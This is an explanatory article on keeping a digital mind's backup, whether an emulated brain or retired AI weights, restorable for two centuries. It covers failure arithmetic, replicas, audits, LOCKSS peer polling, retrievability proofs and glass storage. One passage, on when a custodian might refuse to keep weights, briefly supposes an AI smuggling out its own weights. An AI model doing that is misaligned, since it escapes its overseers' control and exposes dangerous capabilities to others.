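# Keeping a digital mind's backup restorable for centuries: how long custodians and archives last

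## What a custodian must keep, for how long, and with what certainty

A digital mind is a mind that runs as software. The term covers both AI systems with interests of their own and emulated human brains, which are computer models that reproduce the workings of one person's brain closely enough to think and remember as that person does. Because people can copy software, a digital mind could have a backup, meaning a stored, non-running record from which someone could run the mind again. The custodian is the person, company, foundation or state that has undertaken to keep that record.

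No emulated human mind exists. According to *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), no method has yet recorded more than 90 percent of any organism's neurons at once while resolving single cells and single spikes (the electrical pulses that neurons send). Researchers have complete wiring diagrams for the adult fruit fly and a tiny worm, but not for any mammal's whole brain.

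The nearest thing to a stored digital mind at present is the weights of a retired AI model, the numbers learned in training that fix how the model responds. Whether any AI system has interests of its own is an open question, and Alexander and Simon (2026) judge that today's language models do not meet the leading criteria for personhood in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, a legal analysis of how a state could shut down AI systems that had rights. When the AI company Anthropic retires a model, the public normally loses access but the company keeps the weights, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic can't stop humanizing its AI models*. Under its *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic will keep them for at least as long as the company exists. Weights alone may not be enough, though. Alexander and Simon count a shutdown as reversible only if the custodian saves both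 the system's weights and its state. The state would include whatever the running system had come to remember since training, which a file of weights does not contain.

### Why anyone would want a backup a century old

The most obvious use for a backup is to restore a mind after an accident destroys the running copy. *Whole brain emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a roadmap for the field, mentions backup copies as one thing emulation could offer a person. But after an accident, a copy from last week is more useful than one from two centuries ago, so the need for old copies comes from other uses.

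Self-editing is one reason to keep a mind's old backups. Bostrom and Shulman (2023) point out in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* that someone who changes their own motives may fail to foresee the drawbacks, and that the change may itself remove the wish to undo it. They suggest, among other safeguards, letting earlier saved states of a mind observe the effects of a later modification and then approve or veto it. The earlier state must therefore stay runnable until those effects appear, which depends partly on how fast the mind runs. A mind running a hundred times faster than a human would live through a subjective century in one calendar year, and might regret an edit while the custodian's first staff still worked there. A mind running at human speed, or one that changed gradually through thousands of small edits, could easily need its backup kept for a calendar century.

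A pause is measured in calendar time, however fast the mind runs. Alexander and Simon propose that a state could suspend a dangerous AI person until somebody finds a remedy, with periodic reviews and no fixed end. They compare suspension to dreamless sleep, because the system experiences nothing and, if the record is complete, loses nothing. They also say that a permanent suspension is equivalent to deletion. So if a custodian loses the backup ninety years into a pause, the loss amounts to deleting the person without a court order.

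Compensation is another reason to keep backups. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that society may owe it to early AI systems, either for restrictions placed on them for public safety or for the benefits they brought, and that the case for it is strongest once the dangerous period has passed. Preserving copies of those systems' states would let people put safety first and compensate the systems later, though nobody can say when that will be.

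All of this assumes that running a backup brings back the same individual, or at least someone worth bringing back. Bostrom and Shulman hold that an individual can survive this way, much as a person survives a coma. Readers who reject that view will value a backup less, but the custodian's task stays the same.

### When a backup is restorable

A backup is restorable at a given date if four conditions all hold on that date:

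1. The bits are intact.
2. Someone can read them and run them.
3. A custodian exists.
4. The custodian is able and willing to restore the mind.

A custodian must keep both the file and the means to run it. Most people think of storage as the first, and the second is easy to underrate, but a mind can't be restored from a perfect file if no surviving machine can run it. According to *A Use Case Lens on Digital Cultural Heritage* (2025), preserving AI means considering the model together with its training data, its infrastructure and the software it depends on, such as PyTorch, a code library for building and running neural networks.

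The fourth condition can fail while the other three hold. A custodian may lack the money or the hardware, or may refuse, sometimes for respectable reasons. In *On model weight preservation*, the mathematician Häggström considers a company that discovers, some time after release, that a model has extreme abilities in, say, building biological weapons. Keeping the weights might then be unacceptably reckless, he argues, since outsiders could steal them or an AI could smuggle them out, and the company should break its promise to keep them. A law may also require deletion, and Anthropic allows for that exception in its own promise. The stored mind cannot contest such decisions itself, so Alexander and Simon would have the AI person name an agent in advance and would require the government to justify each extension of the pause. A privately held backup has neither protection unless the contract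 includes it.

If the four conditions are independent, the chance that all four hold is the product of their separate chances. If each has a 90% chance of holding in 200 years, that product is 0.9⁴, or about 66%. But conditions often fail together. A bankrupt company, for example, stops checking its disks and paying its engineers in the same month. Such clustering raises the chance that all four hold, but never above the chance of the least likely condition, here 90%. In the worst case, the failures never overlap, and that chance is 100% minus the sum of the four chances of failure, here 60%.

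Strength in one requirement cannot make up for weakness in another. If the bits, the software and the custodian's goodwill each have a 99.9% chance of lasting, but the custodian itself has a 50% chance, the backup has slightly less than a 50% chance of remaining restorable.

### How much data

Nobody knows how large a mind's backup would be, because nobody knows how much detail it would have to include. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore estimated the storage needed for a human brain at several levels of detail. The table converts some of their figures to petabytes (a thousand terabytes, or 10^15 bytes, each).

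| What the record describes | Number of items | Size in petabytes |
|---|---|---|
| Groups of neurons and the links between them | 10^13 connections | 0.05 |
| Single neurons that fire spikes | 10^15 connections | 8 |
| Electrical state of each small compartment of each neuron | 10^16 variables | 10 |
| Small molecules (metabolites) in each compartment | 10^18 variables | 1,000 |
| Proteins in each compartment | 10^19 variables | 10,000 |
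| Every molecule separately | 10^25 molecules | 310 billion |

They called these figures order-of-magnitude estimates and "quite debatable". Even without the last row, the largest estimate is 200,000 times the smallest. Seventeen years later, Zanichelli and colleagues still listed which biological details a faithful emulation needs as one of the field's central unresolved problems.

That uncertainty affects what the custodian should accept. An emulation is a model built from a scan, and building it discards some of the scan's detail. If later generations find that the lost detail mattered, they can recover it only from the original scan. But by the roadmap's figures, a full electron-microscope map of a human brain would take about a million petabytes, 100,000 times as much as the electrical model. It may therefore be a long time before a custodian can store the scan of a human brain.

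AI models are far smaller. Anthropic's announcement gives no file sizes, but a network with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes two terabytes, so 500 such files would fit in a petabyte. No one knows how much the saved state of a long-running AI system would add.

The worked case from here on uses a backup of one petabyte, a round number between the first two rows of the table. That is much larger than a file of weights and much smaller than the estimates for single neurons. If the electrical model is the right level, the backup would need ten times as much storage.

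### How a mind differs from a library

Most of what people know about keeping data for a long time comes from libraries and archives, but their measure of success does not carry over to keeping a single mind. A library of a million books that keeps each one with 99% probability will lose roughly 10,000 of them, but it will still have the rest, and other libraries probably hold many of the lost titles. A custodian who keeps one mind with 99% probability faces a 1% chance of losing everything.

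Partial damage is harder to judge as well. A book with a missing page is still mostly readable, but the effect of damage to a mind's backup depends on where it falls, and a small part of the file may matter a great deal. According to the roadmap, an emulation whose synapses (the connections between neurons) could not change would probably be a severely confused person, unable to form new long-term memories. The rules for how synapses change might take up very little of the file. Other parts might be heavily damaged without anyone noticing. Since scientists cannot yet tell which parts are critical, a custodian has to treat every byte as necessary.

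Nor can anyone recover the missing data from outside records. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a language model trained on a person's diary. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary doesn't mention, the model would most likely invent something plausible, because a diary contains far less information than the writer's brain. A repair made from letters and recordings would have the same defect, and it might be convincing enough that nobody noticed.

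Libraries also protect rare works by spreading copies widely, even publishing them. Each extra copy of a digital mind likewise lowers the chance of loss, but it gives thieves another target. Bostrom and Shulman observe that pirating software can amount to kidnapping and human trafficking when the software is a digital mind.

### The arithmetic of lasting

The hazard rate, written h, is the chance per year that something still in existence ends. If h is the same every year, a fraction 1 − h survives the first year, and (1 − h)^T survives T years. For small hazards this is almost exactly

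chance of lasting T years = exp(−hT).

The same fact is often easier to grasp as a half-life, the time after which half of a group of similar things has gone. The half-life is 0.693 divided by h, and

chance of lasting T years = 2^(−T / half-life).

At a constant hazard of 1% a year, the half-life is 69 years and the chance of lasting 200 years is exp(−2), or 13.5%.

The target for the worked case is that the one-petabyte backup should be restorable after 200 years with 99% probability. Both numbers are choices. Two hundred years is longer than any human career and covers the long pause and the late regret; 99% is a demanding figure, but the remaining 1% is the loss of a whole mind. Running the formula backwards gives the hazard that this target allows:

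h = −ln(0.99) / 200 = 0.01005 / 200 ≈ 0.00005, or about 0.005% a year.

The matching half-life is roughly 13,800 years. Someone with a different target can read off what it would demand:

| Years | Chance of success | Highest total hazard per year | Half-life needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 99% | 0.02% | 3,400 years |
| 200 | 50% | 0.35% | 200 years |
| 200 | 90% | 0.05% | 1,300 years |
| 200 | 99% | 0.005% | 13,800 years |
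| 200 | 99.9% | 0.0005% | 139,000 years |
| 1,000 | 99% | 0.001% | 69,000 years |

Each backup has to last 200 years, not 13,800. The half-life of 13,800 years describes the rate of loss during those 200 years, which is about one loss for every 20,000 years of storage, added up over many backups.

That allowance covers all four conditions together. If the conditions are independent, their hazards add, so an equal split gives each an annual hazard of about 0.00126%, or a 99.75% chance of holding for the full 200 years. At this level, independence hardly matters to a cautious planner, because if each condition has a 0.25% chance of failing, the chance that any of them fails is at most 1%, however they are related.

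The formula treats every failure as final. That is right when the only copy is destroyed, but it overstates the risk from the other conditions, because a new custodian can take over from one that has failed, engineers can sometimes rebuild lost software, and a later board can reverse a refusal. Only a failure that nobody repairs in time counts against the allowance.

Hazards also change from year to year. The sum of each year's hazard then replaces hT, and a short bad period can account for most of the total. Ten years at 0.1% a year use up the entire allowance for two centuries, even if the other 190 years carry no risk.

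A custodian's own record can almost never show that it meets such a target. If a custodian has kept backups for a total of N backup-years without a loss, we can be 95% confident that the annual hazard is below about 3/N. Showing that the hazard is below 0.005% therefore takes about 60,000 backup-years without a loss, such as a thousand backups kept for sixty years. Even that would be enough only if the backups could fail independently, and backups held by one company cannot.

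Any claim to meet the target must rest on a model of how losses happen, and that model may be wrong. Suppose a client is 98% sure that a custodian is as safe as it claims, but thinks there is a 2% chance it is an ordinary organisation with a 1% chance of loss each year. The second possibility alone adds a 1.7% chance of loss over 200 years, which is more than the target allows.

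## Keeping every bit intact: copies, checks and repairs

If we split the example target equally among the four conditions for a restorable backup, the bits need a 99.75% chance of lasting 200 years undamaged. No single disk comes close to that. A custodian therefore keeps several complete copies of the backup, called replicas, and audits them by checking that each is still present and unaltered. When an audit finds damage in one replica, the custodian repairs it from another. The number of replicas needed and how often to audit them depend on what causes the damage.

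### How bits get lost

Among the causes of data loss, drive failure has the best statistics. Backblaze (2026), a cloud storage company, reported an annual failure rate of 1.36% for 2025 across its 344,196 hard drives. That rate is based on 4,317 failures in about 116 million days of combined running time, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cloud storage company releases its 2025 hard drive reliability report*. For the first quarter of 2026, Backblaze reported 1.24% for all its drives and 0.85% for those of 20 terabytes or more, though many of these larger drives are new, and drives fail more often once they pass their normal service life.

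A petabyte fills fifty 20-terabyte drives. At a failure rate of 1.36% a year, there is about an even chance that at least one of the fifty fails within a year, so a single unprotected copy would probably lose data within two years. Over 200 years, a custodian would replace around 136 drives because of failure alone.

Unlike the failure of a whole drive, a latent fault is damage that nobody has noticed yet, such as a disk sector that has become unreadable or that holds the wrong data because the drive once wrote to the wrong place. *Bit Preservation* (Rosenthal, 2010) describes two large studies of such faults. One used records from 1.5 million drives in storage systems made by the company NetApp. Over 41 months, the researchers found more than 400,000 cases of silent corruption. More than 30,000 of them were found only when a system was rebuilding data after a disk failure, which is when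 errors on the remaining disks matter most. In the other study, the physics laboratory CERN wrote about 97 petabytes of test files to its own storage and checked them over six months. About 1.2 billionths of the data had gone permanently bad. At that rate, the worked backup would have 1.2 million damaged bytes after half a year, with no error message for any of them.

Hardware is only part of the problem. Rosenthal, Robertson and colleagues, in *Requirements for Digital Preservation Systems* (2005), list thirteen threats that the designer of an archive should either plan for or openly exclude. They fall roughly into four groups:

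- **Equipment:** failing media, failing hardware, software bugs, errors in transmission, and the loss of outside network services such as domain names.
- **Ageing:** media and hardware that no current machine can connect to, and software that no longer runs.
- **People:** operator error, attack from outside, and attack by insiders.
- **Circumstances:** natural disaster, loss of funding, and the failure of the organisation itself.

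Sending a large file over a network can introduce errors that the network doesn't detect. Rosenthal and colleagues cite a measurement that between one packet in 16 million and one in 10 billion arrives with an error that the network's own check misses. A petabyte fills about 670 billion ordinary 1,500-byte packets, so a single transfer could deliver 70 to 40,000 bad ones, and a custodian has to check the whole file again after every copy.

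People who run archives tend to worry most about human action, whether deliberate or accidental. *Preservation Principles*, from LOCKSS (Lots Of Copies Keep Stuff Safe), a Stanford programme that has helped libraries preserve electronic journals since 1999, names it as the greatest threat to digital information. The page gives no figures or ranking of causes, and LOCKSS has an interest in the claim because its software is meant to withstand this threat. The few available numbers are consistent with the claim. Rosenthal passes on an estimate that operator error caused three-quarters of all data losses over 20 years at the San Diego Supercomputer Center. That is one person's account of one centre, and better evidence is scarce because institutions usually hide their losses. Rosenthal and colleagues knew of several incidents they could not cite for this reason, and proposed a confidential reporting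 scheme like the one NASA runs for aviation.

The threats also trigger one another. Operators make more mistakes when they are dealing with a flood or a failed machine. A hardware fault can push software into a state its programmers never tested. Reliability estimates that treat every fault as independent can therefore be far too optimistic.

### A petabyte for a century

Rosenthal argued that anyone who claims to have solved bit preservation should be able to keep a petabyte for a century with at least an even chance that no bit changes. He considered this a low bar. It is stricter than most libraries need, but it suits a mind's backup, in which every byte has to count as necessary.

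The simplest model treats bits like radioactive atoms: each has the same small chance of flipping in any year, regardless of what the others do. If the half-life of a bit is H years, one bit lasts a century with probability 2^(−100/H). A petabyte contains 8 × 10^15 bits, so

chance that all of them last a century = 2^(−8 × 10^15 × 100 / H).

For an even chance the exponent must equal −1, which gives

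H = 8 × 10^15 × 100 = 8 × 10^17 years,

or about 60 million times the age of the universe. The worked target is stricter. It covers twice the time and allows a 0.25% chance of damage instead of 50%, so the half-life has to be about 550 times longer, roughly 4.4 × 10^20 years.

Nobody could test a storage system against such a number. Rosenthal imagines watching a thousand one-petabyte systems for a year. If they only just met his requirement, about seven bits would flip across all of them (he says five, from a rougher approximation). The testers would have to compare every bit with its original and make fewer than one mistake in 10^19 comparisons, or their own errors would obscure the result. At the half-life needed for the worked target, the same thousand systems would produce one flipped bit every 80 years. To be 95% confident that they met the target, testers would have to see no flips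 for about 240 years, which is longer than the backup has to last.

Vendors nevertheless quote very long times to data loss. Sun Microsystems advertised a storage system with a mean time to data loss of 2.4 million years, though its terms of sale disclaimed any liability for lost data. The figure can only have come from a model, and even a correct average is a poor guide to the near future. Rosenthal points out that the average could still be 2.4 million years if three systems out of ten lost data in their first year and the other seven lasted for millions of years.

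Replacing the equipment every five years does not reduce the requirement to keeping a petabyte intact for five years, because the bits are at risk for the same total time and each move can introduce errors.

A bad sector or a misplaced write damages thousands of neighbouring bits at once. Rosenthal says that this makes failure more likely than the simple model suggests, which is true when the same event hits several replicas. Within one copy, however, clustering makes failure less likely, because at a given average rate of bit decay, a file is more likely to escape damage altogether if the damage is concentrated in a few places. The required half-life is therefore probably too strict for a single copy, but this makes little practical difference. Even if all the damage in CERN's test had come in solid one-megabyte patches, a petabyte would still have taken about one hit in six months. On Rosenthal's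 figures, CERN's storage had a bit half-life of at most 2 × 10^8 years, at least a billion times too short.

Better disks will not close a gap of that size. Replicas and repairs might.

### What audits do for a pair of disks

In *A Fresh Look at the Reliability of Long-term Digital Storage* (2006), Baker, Shah and colleagues built a simple model of how data stored in two copies is lost. Loss occurs only when one copy fails and the other also fails before someone repairs the first.

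How long that dangerous period lasts depends on the kind of fault. After a visible fault, such as a dead disk, repair starts at once, so the period is just the repair time. After a latent fault, nothing happens until somebody finds it, and the dangerous period is the detection time plus the repair time. The model needs six quantities:

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| MV | average time until a visible fault |
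| ML | average time until a latent fault |
| MRV | average time to repair a visible fault |
| MRL | average time to repair a latent fault |
| MDL | average time to detect a latent fault |
| α | correlation factor: 1 if faults are independent, smaller if one fault makes another more likely |

If the dangerous periods are short compared with the time between faults, the formula in the paper can be rearranged as

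yearly rate of data loss = (1/α) × (MRV/MV + (MDL + MRL)/ML) × (1/MV + 1/ML).

The first bracket is the fraction of the time that one copy spends damaged. The second is the rate at which the other copy develops faults. Dividing by α accounts for correlation: if α is 0.1, a second fault is ten times as likely while the first is unrepaired. (All times are in years here.)

Baker and colleagues then put in figures for a pair of 146-gigabyte disks of the time. The manufacturer gave an average of 1.4 million hours before a visible fault, and copying a full disk took 20 minutes. Following an earlier study, they assumed that latent faults were five times as common as visible ones, which gives one every 280,000 hours, or 32 years. They got these results:

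| Case | Mean time to data loss | Chance of loss within 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| No audits | 32 years | 79.0% |
| An audit three times a year | 6,129 years | 0.8% |
| The same audits, with α = 0.1 | 613 years | 7.8% |
| Latent faults 50 times rarer, but no effective detection, with α = 0.1 | 160 years | 26.8% |

Without audits, a latent fault stays in place until the other disk fails, so nearly every latent fault eventually causes data loss. With an audit every four months, a fault goes undetected for two months on average. The disks in the last row are much better but unaudited, and they still protect data less well than ordinary disks that are audited.

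The percentages are rough. Allowing for either disk to fail first would about double the risk in the two audited cases. But the calculation overstates the risk by treating any two latent faults as a loss, even if they damage different parts of the two disks and each disk could repair the other. The comparisons between rows are more useful than the values. The 0.8% risk doesn't apply to a whole mind, because a petabyte would need about 6,850 pairs of such disks. At the same rate of loss, a pair would lose data every eleven months on average.

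The paper concludes that custodians should find latent faults quickly, automate repair so that it is fast and cheap, and make the replicas more independent of each other. Detecting faults quickly depends largely on reading the data often, since a fault goes unnoticed for an average of half the interval between audits. This favours keeping copies on machines that are switched on and connected. To audit tapes in a vault, someone has to fetch them, mount them and put them back, and could drop or mislay one at any step.

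Independence turns out to matter more than the number of copies. With r copies, quick detection and similar rates for both kinds of fault, the formula becomes

mean time to data loss = MV × (α × MV / MRV)^(r − 1).

For the disks in the example, MV/MRV is about 4 million, so each extra copy would make the data last 4 million times longer if faults were independent (α = 1). That figure is unrealistic because faults are never fully independent in practice. Baker and colleagues argue that α could be as low as 0.000002, for instance if a bug in the recovery software tends to strike during a repair. At that value, an extra copy multiplies the expected life by only about ten.

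Most sources of correlated failure, the loss of several replicas through one cause, are ordinary. Disks bought together come from one factory batch and wear out together. In a six-month log of 368 drives at Berkeley, a single power cut accounted for 22% of all machine restarts. On 11 September 2001 a data centre in New York was destroyed. Its work switched correctly to a second centre across the river, but staff could not get through the streets to reach it, and eventually it stopped as well. An administrator who has the password to every replica can erase them all by mistake. The British Library designed its archive so that no administrator could affect more than one replica. Baker and colleagues think this is probably safer than requiring two people to approve each dangerous command, since in a crisis both are likely to misunderstand the situation in the same way.

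Audits and repairs carry risks too. Reading a disk wears it slightly, and an attacker may be able to get in through the audit software. A faulty automatic repair program is worse, because it can overwrite good replicas with damaged data as quickly as it would have repaired bad ones.

### Comparing copies without a master list

Audits usually rely on a checksum, or more exactly a message digest. This is a short string computed from a file that will almost certainly change if any bit of the file changes. The custodian computes the digest when the backup arrives and stores it in a list, then recomputes it at each audit and compares the two.

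Rosenthal and colleagues identify several weaknesses in checking files against stored digests. The digest must also survive intact, so a mismatch means that either the file or the digest has changed. Keeping the digests safe requires a second preservation system, which needs its own checks. Digest algorithms can also become insecure over time. The widely used MD5 and SHA-1 appeared to be broken by 2005, and once an algorithm is broken, an attacker may be able to make a different file with the same digest. The public may not learn of the break until long after it happens. In the simplest attack, an insider who can edit the list of digests changes a file and replaces its digest, so every later audit passes.

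LOCKSS has no master list. Each participating library runs its own machine, called a peer, with its own copy of the journals it has chosen to keep, and the peers check their copies against one another. Maniatis, Rosenthal and colleagues (2003), in *Preserving Peer Replicas By Rate-Limited Sampled Voting in LOCKSS*, set out the procedure, which they call an opinion poll. A poll on one item works like this:

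1. About every three months, a peer picks a random sample of other peers that hold the same item and invites them to vote.
2. Each voter computes a new digest from its own copy together with a random value that it received for this poll. An old digest is useless, so the voter must actually have the file.
3. The first peer computes the same digests from its own copy and counts how many votes match.
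4. If nearly all match, it does nothing until the next poll.
5. If nearly all disagree, it treats its own copy as damaged, fetches a replacement from one of the peers that disagreed, and checks the votes again.
6. If the result is anywhere in between, the software changes nothing and alerts the library's staff.

*Attrition Defenses for a Peer-to-Peer Digital Preservation System*, a later paper on the protocol, gives disagreement with 80% of the votes as an example of a landslide. In the earlier design, a peer invited 20 others to vote, needed at least ten valid votes, and alerted staff if more than three votes were in the minority.

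To change the journal everywhere, an attacker now has to change most of the copies without producing a split vote along the way. Acting quickly does not help much, because a healthy peer replaces its copy only after losing a poll that it started itself, on its own schedule. The design also makes each voter do a good deal of computing, and regularly adds peers that the library's staff know personally to the pool of voters, so that strangers cannot fill it.

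Maniatis and colleagues tested this by simulating 1,000 peers and an attacker with unlimited computing power. The attacker took over some of the peers, behaved well for up to 20 years to gain influence, and then attacked for up to ten. They counted the damage as irrecoverable if more than half of the copies went bad. With the strongest setting for adding trusted peers, the attacker never caused irrecoverable damage after taking over up to 34% of the network, and from 35% upwards he succeeded in at most 12% of the runs. Even if random damage hit every copy once in five years, far more often than the developers had seen in practice, the average library would get a false alarm only about once in 120 years.

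A mind's backup would not have a thousand replicas. With eight, an attacker who takes over three controls more than a third, and there are too few peers to draw a sample the attacker can't predict. The rule that machines repair only clear cases and people decide the rest still applies. The design also offers some protection against theft. A peer will send a replacement only to a peer that has already proved, by voting correctly, that it had the item, so an outsider cannot get a first copy by claiming that his own is damaged.

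Polling cannot detect damage that every replica shares. The libraries each collect their journals from the publisher, so a bad download at one library shows up as a mismatch. The replicas of a mind would all be copies of one original file. If that file was damaged before anyone copied it, they will match each other for 200 years. The first custodian therefore has to check the file against its source before copying it, and a digest taken at the source is the natural way to do it. Rosenthal and colleagues recommend using stored digests and mutual comparison together, because the combination resists damage better than either method alone.

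### Testing a custodian from outside

A client who stores a backup with a distant company may want to check it without trusting the company's own audits. Downloading a petabyte takes three months on a one-gigabit line, and storage companies often charge for data sent out. In *Selecting efficient and reliable preservation strategies*, a simulation study of how libraries can keep digital collections, Altman and Landau (2019) call this transfer a bottleneck to outside auditing. They suggest that storage companies let clients request a digest of any part of a file combined with a nonce, a random number the client makes up for that one test. Because the nonce is new, the company cannot have prepared the answer earlier and deleted the file.

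The client still has to know the right answer. Someone who holds another replica can compute it. Otherwise, the client can prepare questions and answers before handing over the file and use each pair once. One test a week for 200 years requires about 10,400 answers, which at 32 bytes each take up a third of a megabyte. The client must keep the list secret, because a custodian who obtained it could delete the backup and still pass the tests.

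A proof of retrievability goes further, because a test that reads only a tiny part of the file gives the client good evidence that all of it could be recovered. Before handing over the backup, the client adds error-correcting data, redundant information from which missing pieces can be recomputed. In this example, he adds enough to rebuild the file from any 99% of its blocks. He also attaches to each block a short tag computed with a secret key, so that he can later recognise a genuine block without having the file. At each test, he picks blocks at random and asks for them with their tags.

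Suppose the custodian has lost more than 1% of the blocks, so that the file is beyond repair. The chance that 460 randomly chosen blocks are all intact is less than 0.99^460, or about 1%. A second such test reduces the chance of missing the loss to one in ten thousand. If the custodian has lost less than 1%, the test may well miss the loss, but the error-correcting data can restore the missing blocks. With one-kilobyte blocks, the client downloads about half a megabyte per test, and some schemes combine the requested blocks into one short reply.

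The error-correcting data is essential because, without it, a random sample would easily catch a custodian who had lost a tenth of the file but almost never one who had lost a single sector, which may be enough to harm a mind. Altman and Landau warn about a similar problem in routine audits. If a custodian checks a random tenth of the data each month, some parts will come up twice and others not at all. After as many random picks as there are blocks, about 37% of the blocks remain unchecked. They recommend working through the whole collection in a fixed cycle, for example 2% each week, so that every part is checked within a year.

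Passing the test shows that the custodian could produce the file that day, but not that it could do so next year or would hand the file over. It also doesn't show that two custodians have separate copies, since both might rent space from the same storage company and answer from the same disks. Altman and Landau therefore want providers to disclose whose storage they use, in a way that outsiders can verify.

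### How many copies?

A few copies are enough to protect a file against random damage, provided that the custodian divides it into small blocks and repairs each one separately. If a petabyte file were treated as a single object, every copy would soon be damaged. When it is divided into a trillion one-kilobyte blocks, data is lost only if the same block goes bad in every copy between two audits.

CERN's rate of corruption comes to about 2.4 million damaged bytes per petabyte per year. In the worst case each of them falls in a different block, so that a block has a 2.4 in a million chance of going bad in a year. With one audit a year and independent damage, the arithmetic for 200 years is:

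| Replicas | Blocks lost per year, on average | Chance of losing any block in 200 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.4 million | certain |
| 2 | 6 | practically certain |
| 3 | 0.000014 | 0.3% |
| 4 | 3 × 10^−11 | less than one in a hundred million |

Three replicas just miss the 0.25% allowance, and four meet it by a very wide margin. So the bit half-life in Rosenthal's puzzle is achievable in theory with storage no better than CERN's, provided the replicas fail independently. But if a single event, such as a bad software update or sabotage by an administrator, destroys all the replicas once in a thousand years on average, the chance of loss over 200 years is 18%, whether there are four replicas or forty. To stay within the allowance, such events would have to happen less than once in 80,000 years on average.

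Altman and Landau tried to include these wider causes by running hundreds of thousands of simulations with failures at four levels: disk sectors, local conditions such as broken air conditioning, whole storage providers, and shocks such as recessions or wars that make several providers fail together. Three copies with a yearly audit did better than five unaudited copies. Five copies with a yearly audit were enough to preserve a collection for a century with disks of any plausible quality. Over 30 to 100 years, though, that plan worked only if the providers had half-lives of at least eight to ten years, and Altman and Landau thought it optimistic to expect that of every provider.

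Shocks were much harder to survive. When a shock could remove two providers at once, five copies with quarterly audits still left a high risk of total loss over ten years. When it could remove three, even nine copies with monthly audits were not enough, but eight copies with weekly audits might be. Frequent checks help because a client who finds a provider gone can start filling a replacement before the next shock. The weekly check can be quick because it only has to confirm that the provider still exists and has the data. The paper's general advice is to keep five copies in all but the most dire circumstances and seven or eight for severe upheavals, with 2% of the data checked each week.

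That agrees well with the best-known rule of thumb. Rosenthal, one of the developers of LOCKSS, says that system needs at least about seven copies. He adds that the figure is based on experience, not data, and that people wrongly quote it as a rule for every system. He thinks no data could settle the right number, because the threats that do most of the damage, such as operator error and insider attack, depend on the details of each system and victims conceal them. He expects any model's estimate to be too low.

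The agreement is therefore weaker support than it looks. Altman and Landau chose how often shocks strike and how many providers each one hits, and their result of eight depends on shocks hitting at most three. They also count sabotage separately. Outvoting two corrupted auditors takes seven replicas, or ten if a shock has already destroyed another three. Seven or eight is a reasonable starting point for a backup placed today, but nobody has shown that it achieves 99.75% over 200 years.

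A mind's backup is so large that replacing a lost replica is slow, a problem that libraries with smaller collections don't have. Copying a petabyte to a new replica takes about 93 days at one gigabit per second. Even if a weekly check finds the loss within days, the backup remains one replica short for three months. The custodian needs a connection at least ten times as fast, or an empty spare already in place.

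Encryption can protect the extra replicas from thieves, but losing the key makes every replica unreadable. Altman and Landau would keep at least four copies of the key, away from the organisations that store the data, and check them every month. The designers of LOCKSS avoided long-term secrets because over decades they tend to get lost or leak. A library can do without such secrets because its journals are already published, but someone depositing a mind's backup probably can't, and has to treat the key as a second, very small backup that must last just as long.

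The simulations also depend on a client who keeps checking the copies for the whole period, notices when a provider has gone and pays for a new one. A stored mind can't do any of this, so its copies are in effect unaudited unless its custodians audit each other or someone outside has the job and the money to do it. In the simulations, no reasonable number of unaudited copies kept a collection safe over long periods.

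## Choosing between maintained storage and sealed long-life media

A custodian can try to avoid this dependence on constant checking by choosing a different medium. Maintained storage uses ordinary disks or tape, which staff check, repair and replace on a schedule. Sealed storage uses a medium meant to last for centuries, such as glass or film, which the custodian writes once and then leaves alone.

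### How long disks and tape stay in service

Data centres replace hard disks about every five years, although the magnetic record on them would last about twenty-five, according to Rosenthal's talk *Archival Storage* (2025). Newer drives hold more in the same space, so it is more economical to replace old ones even while they still work. Seagate once built drives with a 25-year life and found that nobody would pay extra for them.

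Seagate's largest drives in production in March 2026 held 44 terabytes (Blocks & Files, *Seagate HAMRs out production deal for 44TB Mozaic4+ drives with hyperscaler*, 2026), and the company plans to reach 100. Twenty-three of the 44-terabyte drives would hold the one-petabyte backup in the worked example. They may be hard to buy, though, as Shilov (2026) reports in *Seagate to start qualifying record-setting 50TB HDDs in 2027* that most drives are sold out through 2028. A custodian on a five-year cycle can't always wait for the market to improve.

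Tape lasts longer. The manufacturer HPE rates its cartridges in LTO, the standard tape format, for up to 30 years under recommended storage conditions, but few large archives wait that long to replace their tapes. The Library of Congress moves its data to new tape roughly every seven years and replaces its tape robots after about twenty, Rosenthal notes. Fujifilm planned to ship 40-terabyte LTO cartridges from January 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Fujifilm to begin shipping LTO Ultrium 10 40TB tape cartridges*.

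A tape cartridge is useful only while a drive exists that can read it. IBM warns that the current generation of drives, LTO-10, cannot read LTO-9 or LTO-8 cartridges. Someone who finds a perfect LTO-9 tape in 2050 will also need a working LTO-9 drive and a computer that can operate it.

Moving the data to newer media avoids this problem, though copying can introduce errors. When the Library of Congress began moving its collections to Amazon's cloud, about one digest in a million failed to match, so a custodian should keep the old copy until the new copy's digests match.

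### Writing data inside glass

Project Silica, at Microsoft Research, set out to make a medium that would never need such a move. Its writer fires laser pulses that last femtoseconds (millionths of a billionth of a second) into a glass plate. Each pulse changes a tiny spot below the surface, called a voxel, and the laser can make ten million of them a second. The team developed two kinds:

- **Birefringent voxels.** One pulse makes a microscopic void and a second stretches it in one of eight directions, set by the polarisation of the light. The direction encodes the data. To save time, the writer splits every pulse, so that one part starts a new void while the other part stretches the previous one. This works well only in fused silica, a very pure and expensive glass.
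- **Phase voxels.** A single pulse changes how strongly the glass bends light, at one of four strengths. This works in borosilicate glass, the material of oven doors.

A microscope reads a plate by photographing it layer by layer, and a machine-learning program turns the images into bits. The program is needed because neighbouring voxels blur into one another. A phase-voxel reader needs one camera instead of three or four, according to Microsoft Research's *Project Silica's advances in glass storage technology*.

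The team published its results in *Nature* in February 2026. A fused-silica plate 12 centimetres square and 2 millimetres thick held 4.84 terabytes in 301 layers, and a borosilicate plate of the same size held 2.02 terabytes. Heating tests on phase voxels in borosilicate pointed to a life of more than 10,000 years. The journal's press release, Nature Asia's *Engineering* (2026), gives that lifetime alongside the 4.84-terabyte capacity, but the tests were on the 2.02-terabyte version.

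Writing is slow. With four beams, the team reached 65.9 megabits a second, so a petabyte would take nearly four years. Its simulations suggest that 16 or more beams should be possible. Sixteen would cut the time to about a year, and splitting the data among several writing devices could cut it further.

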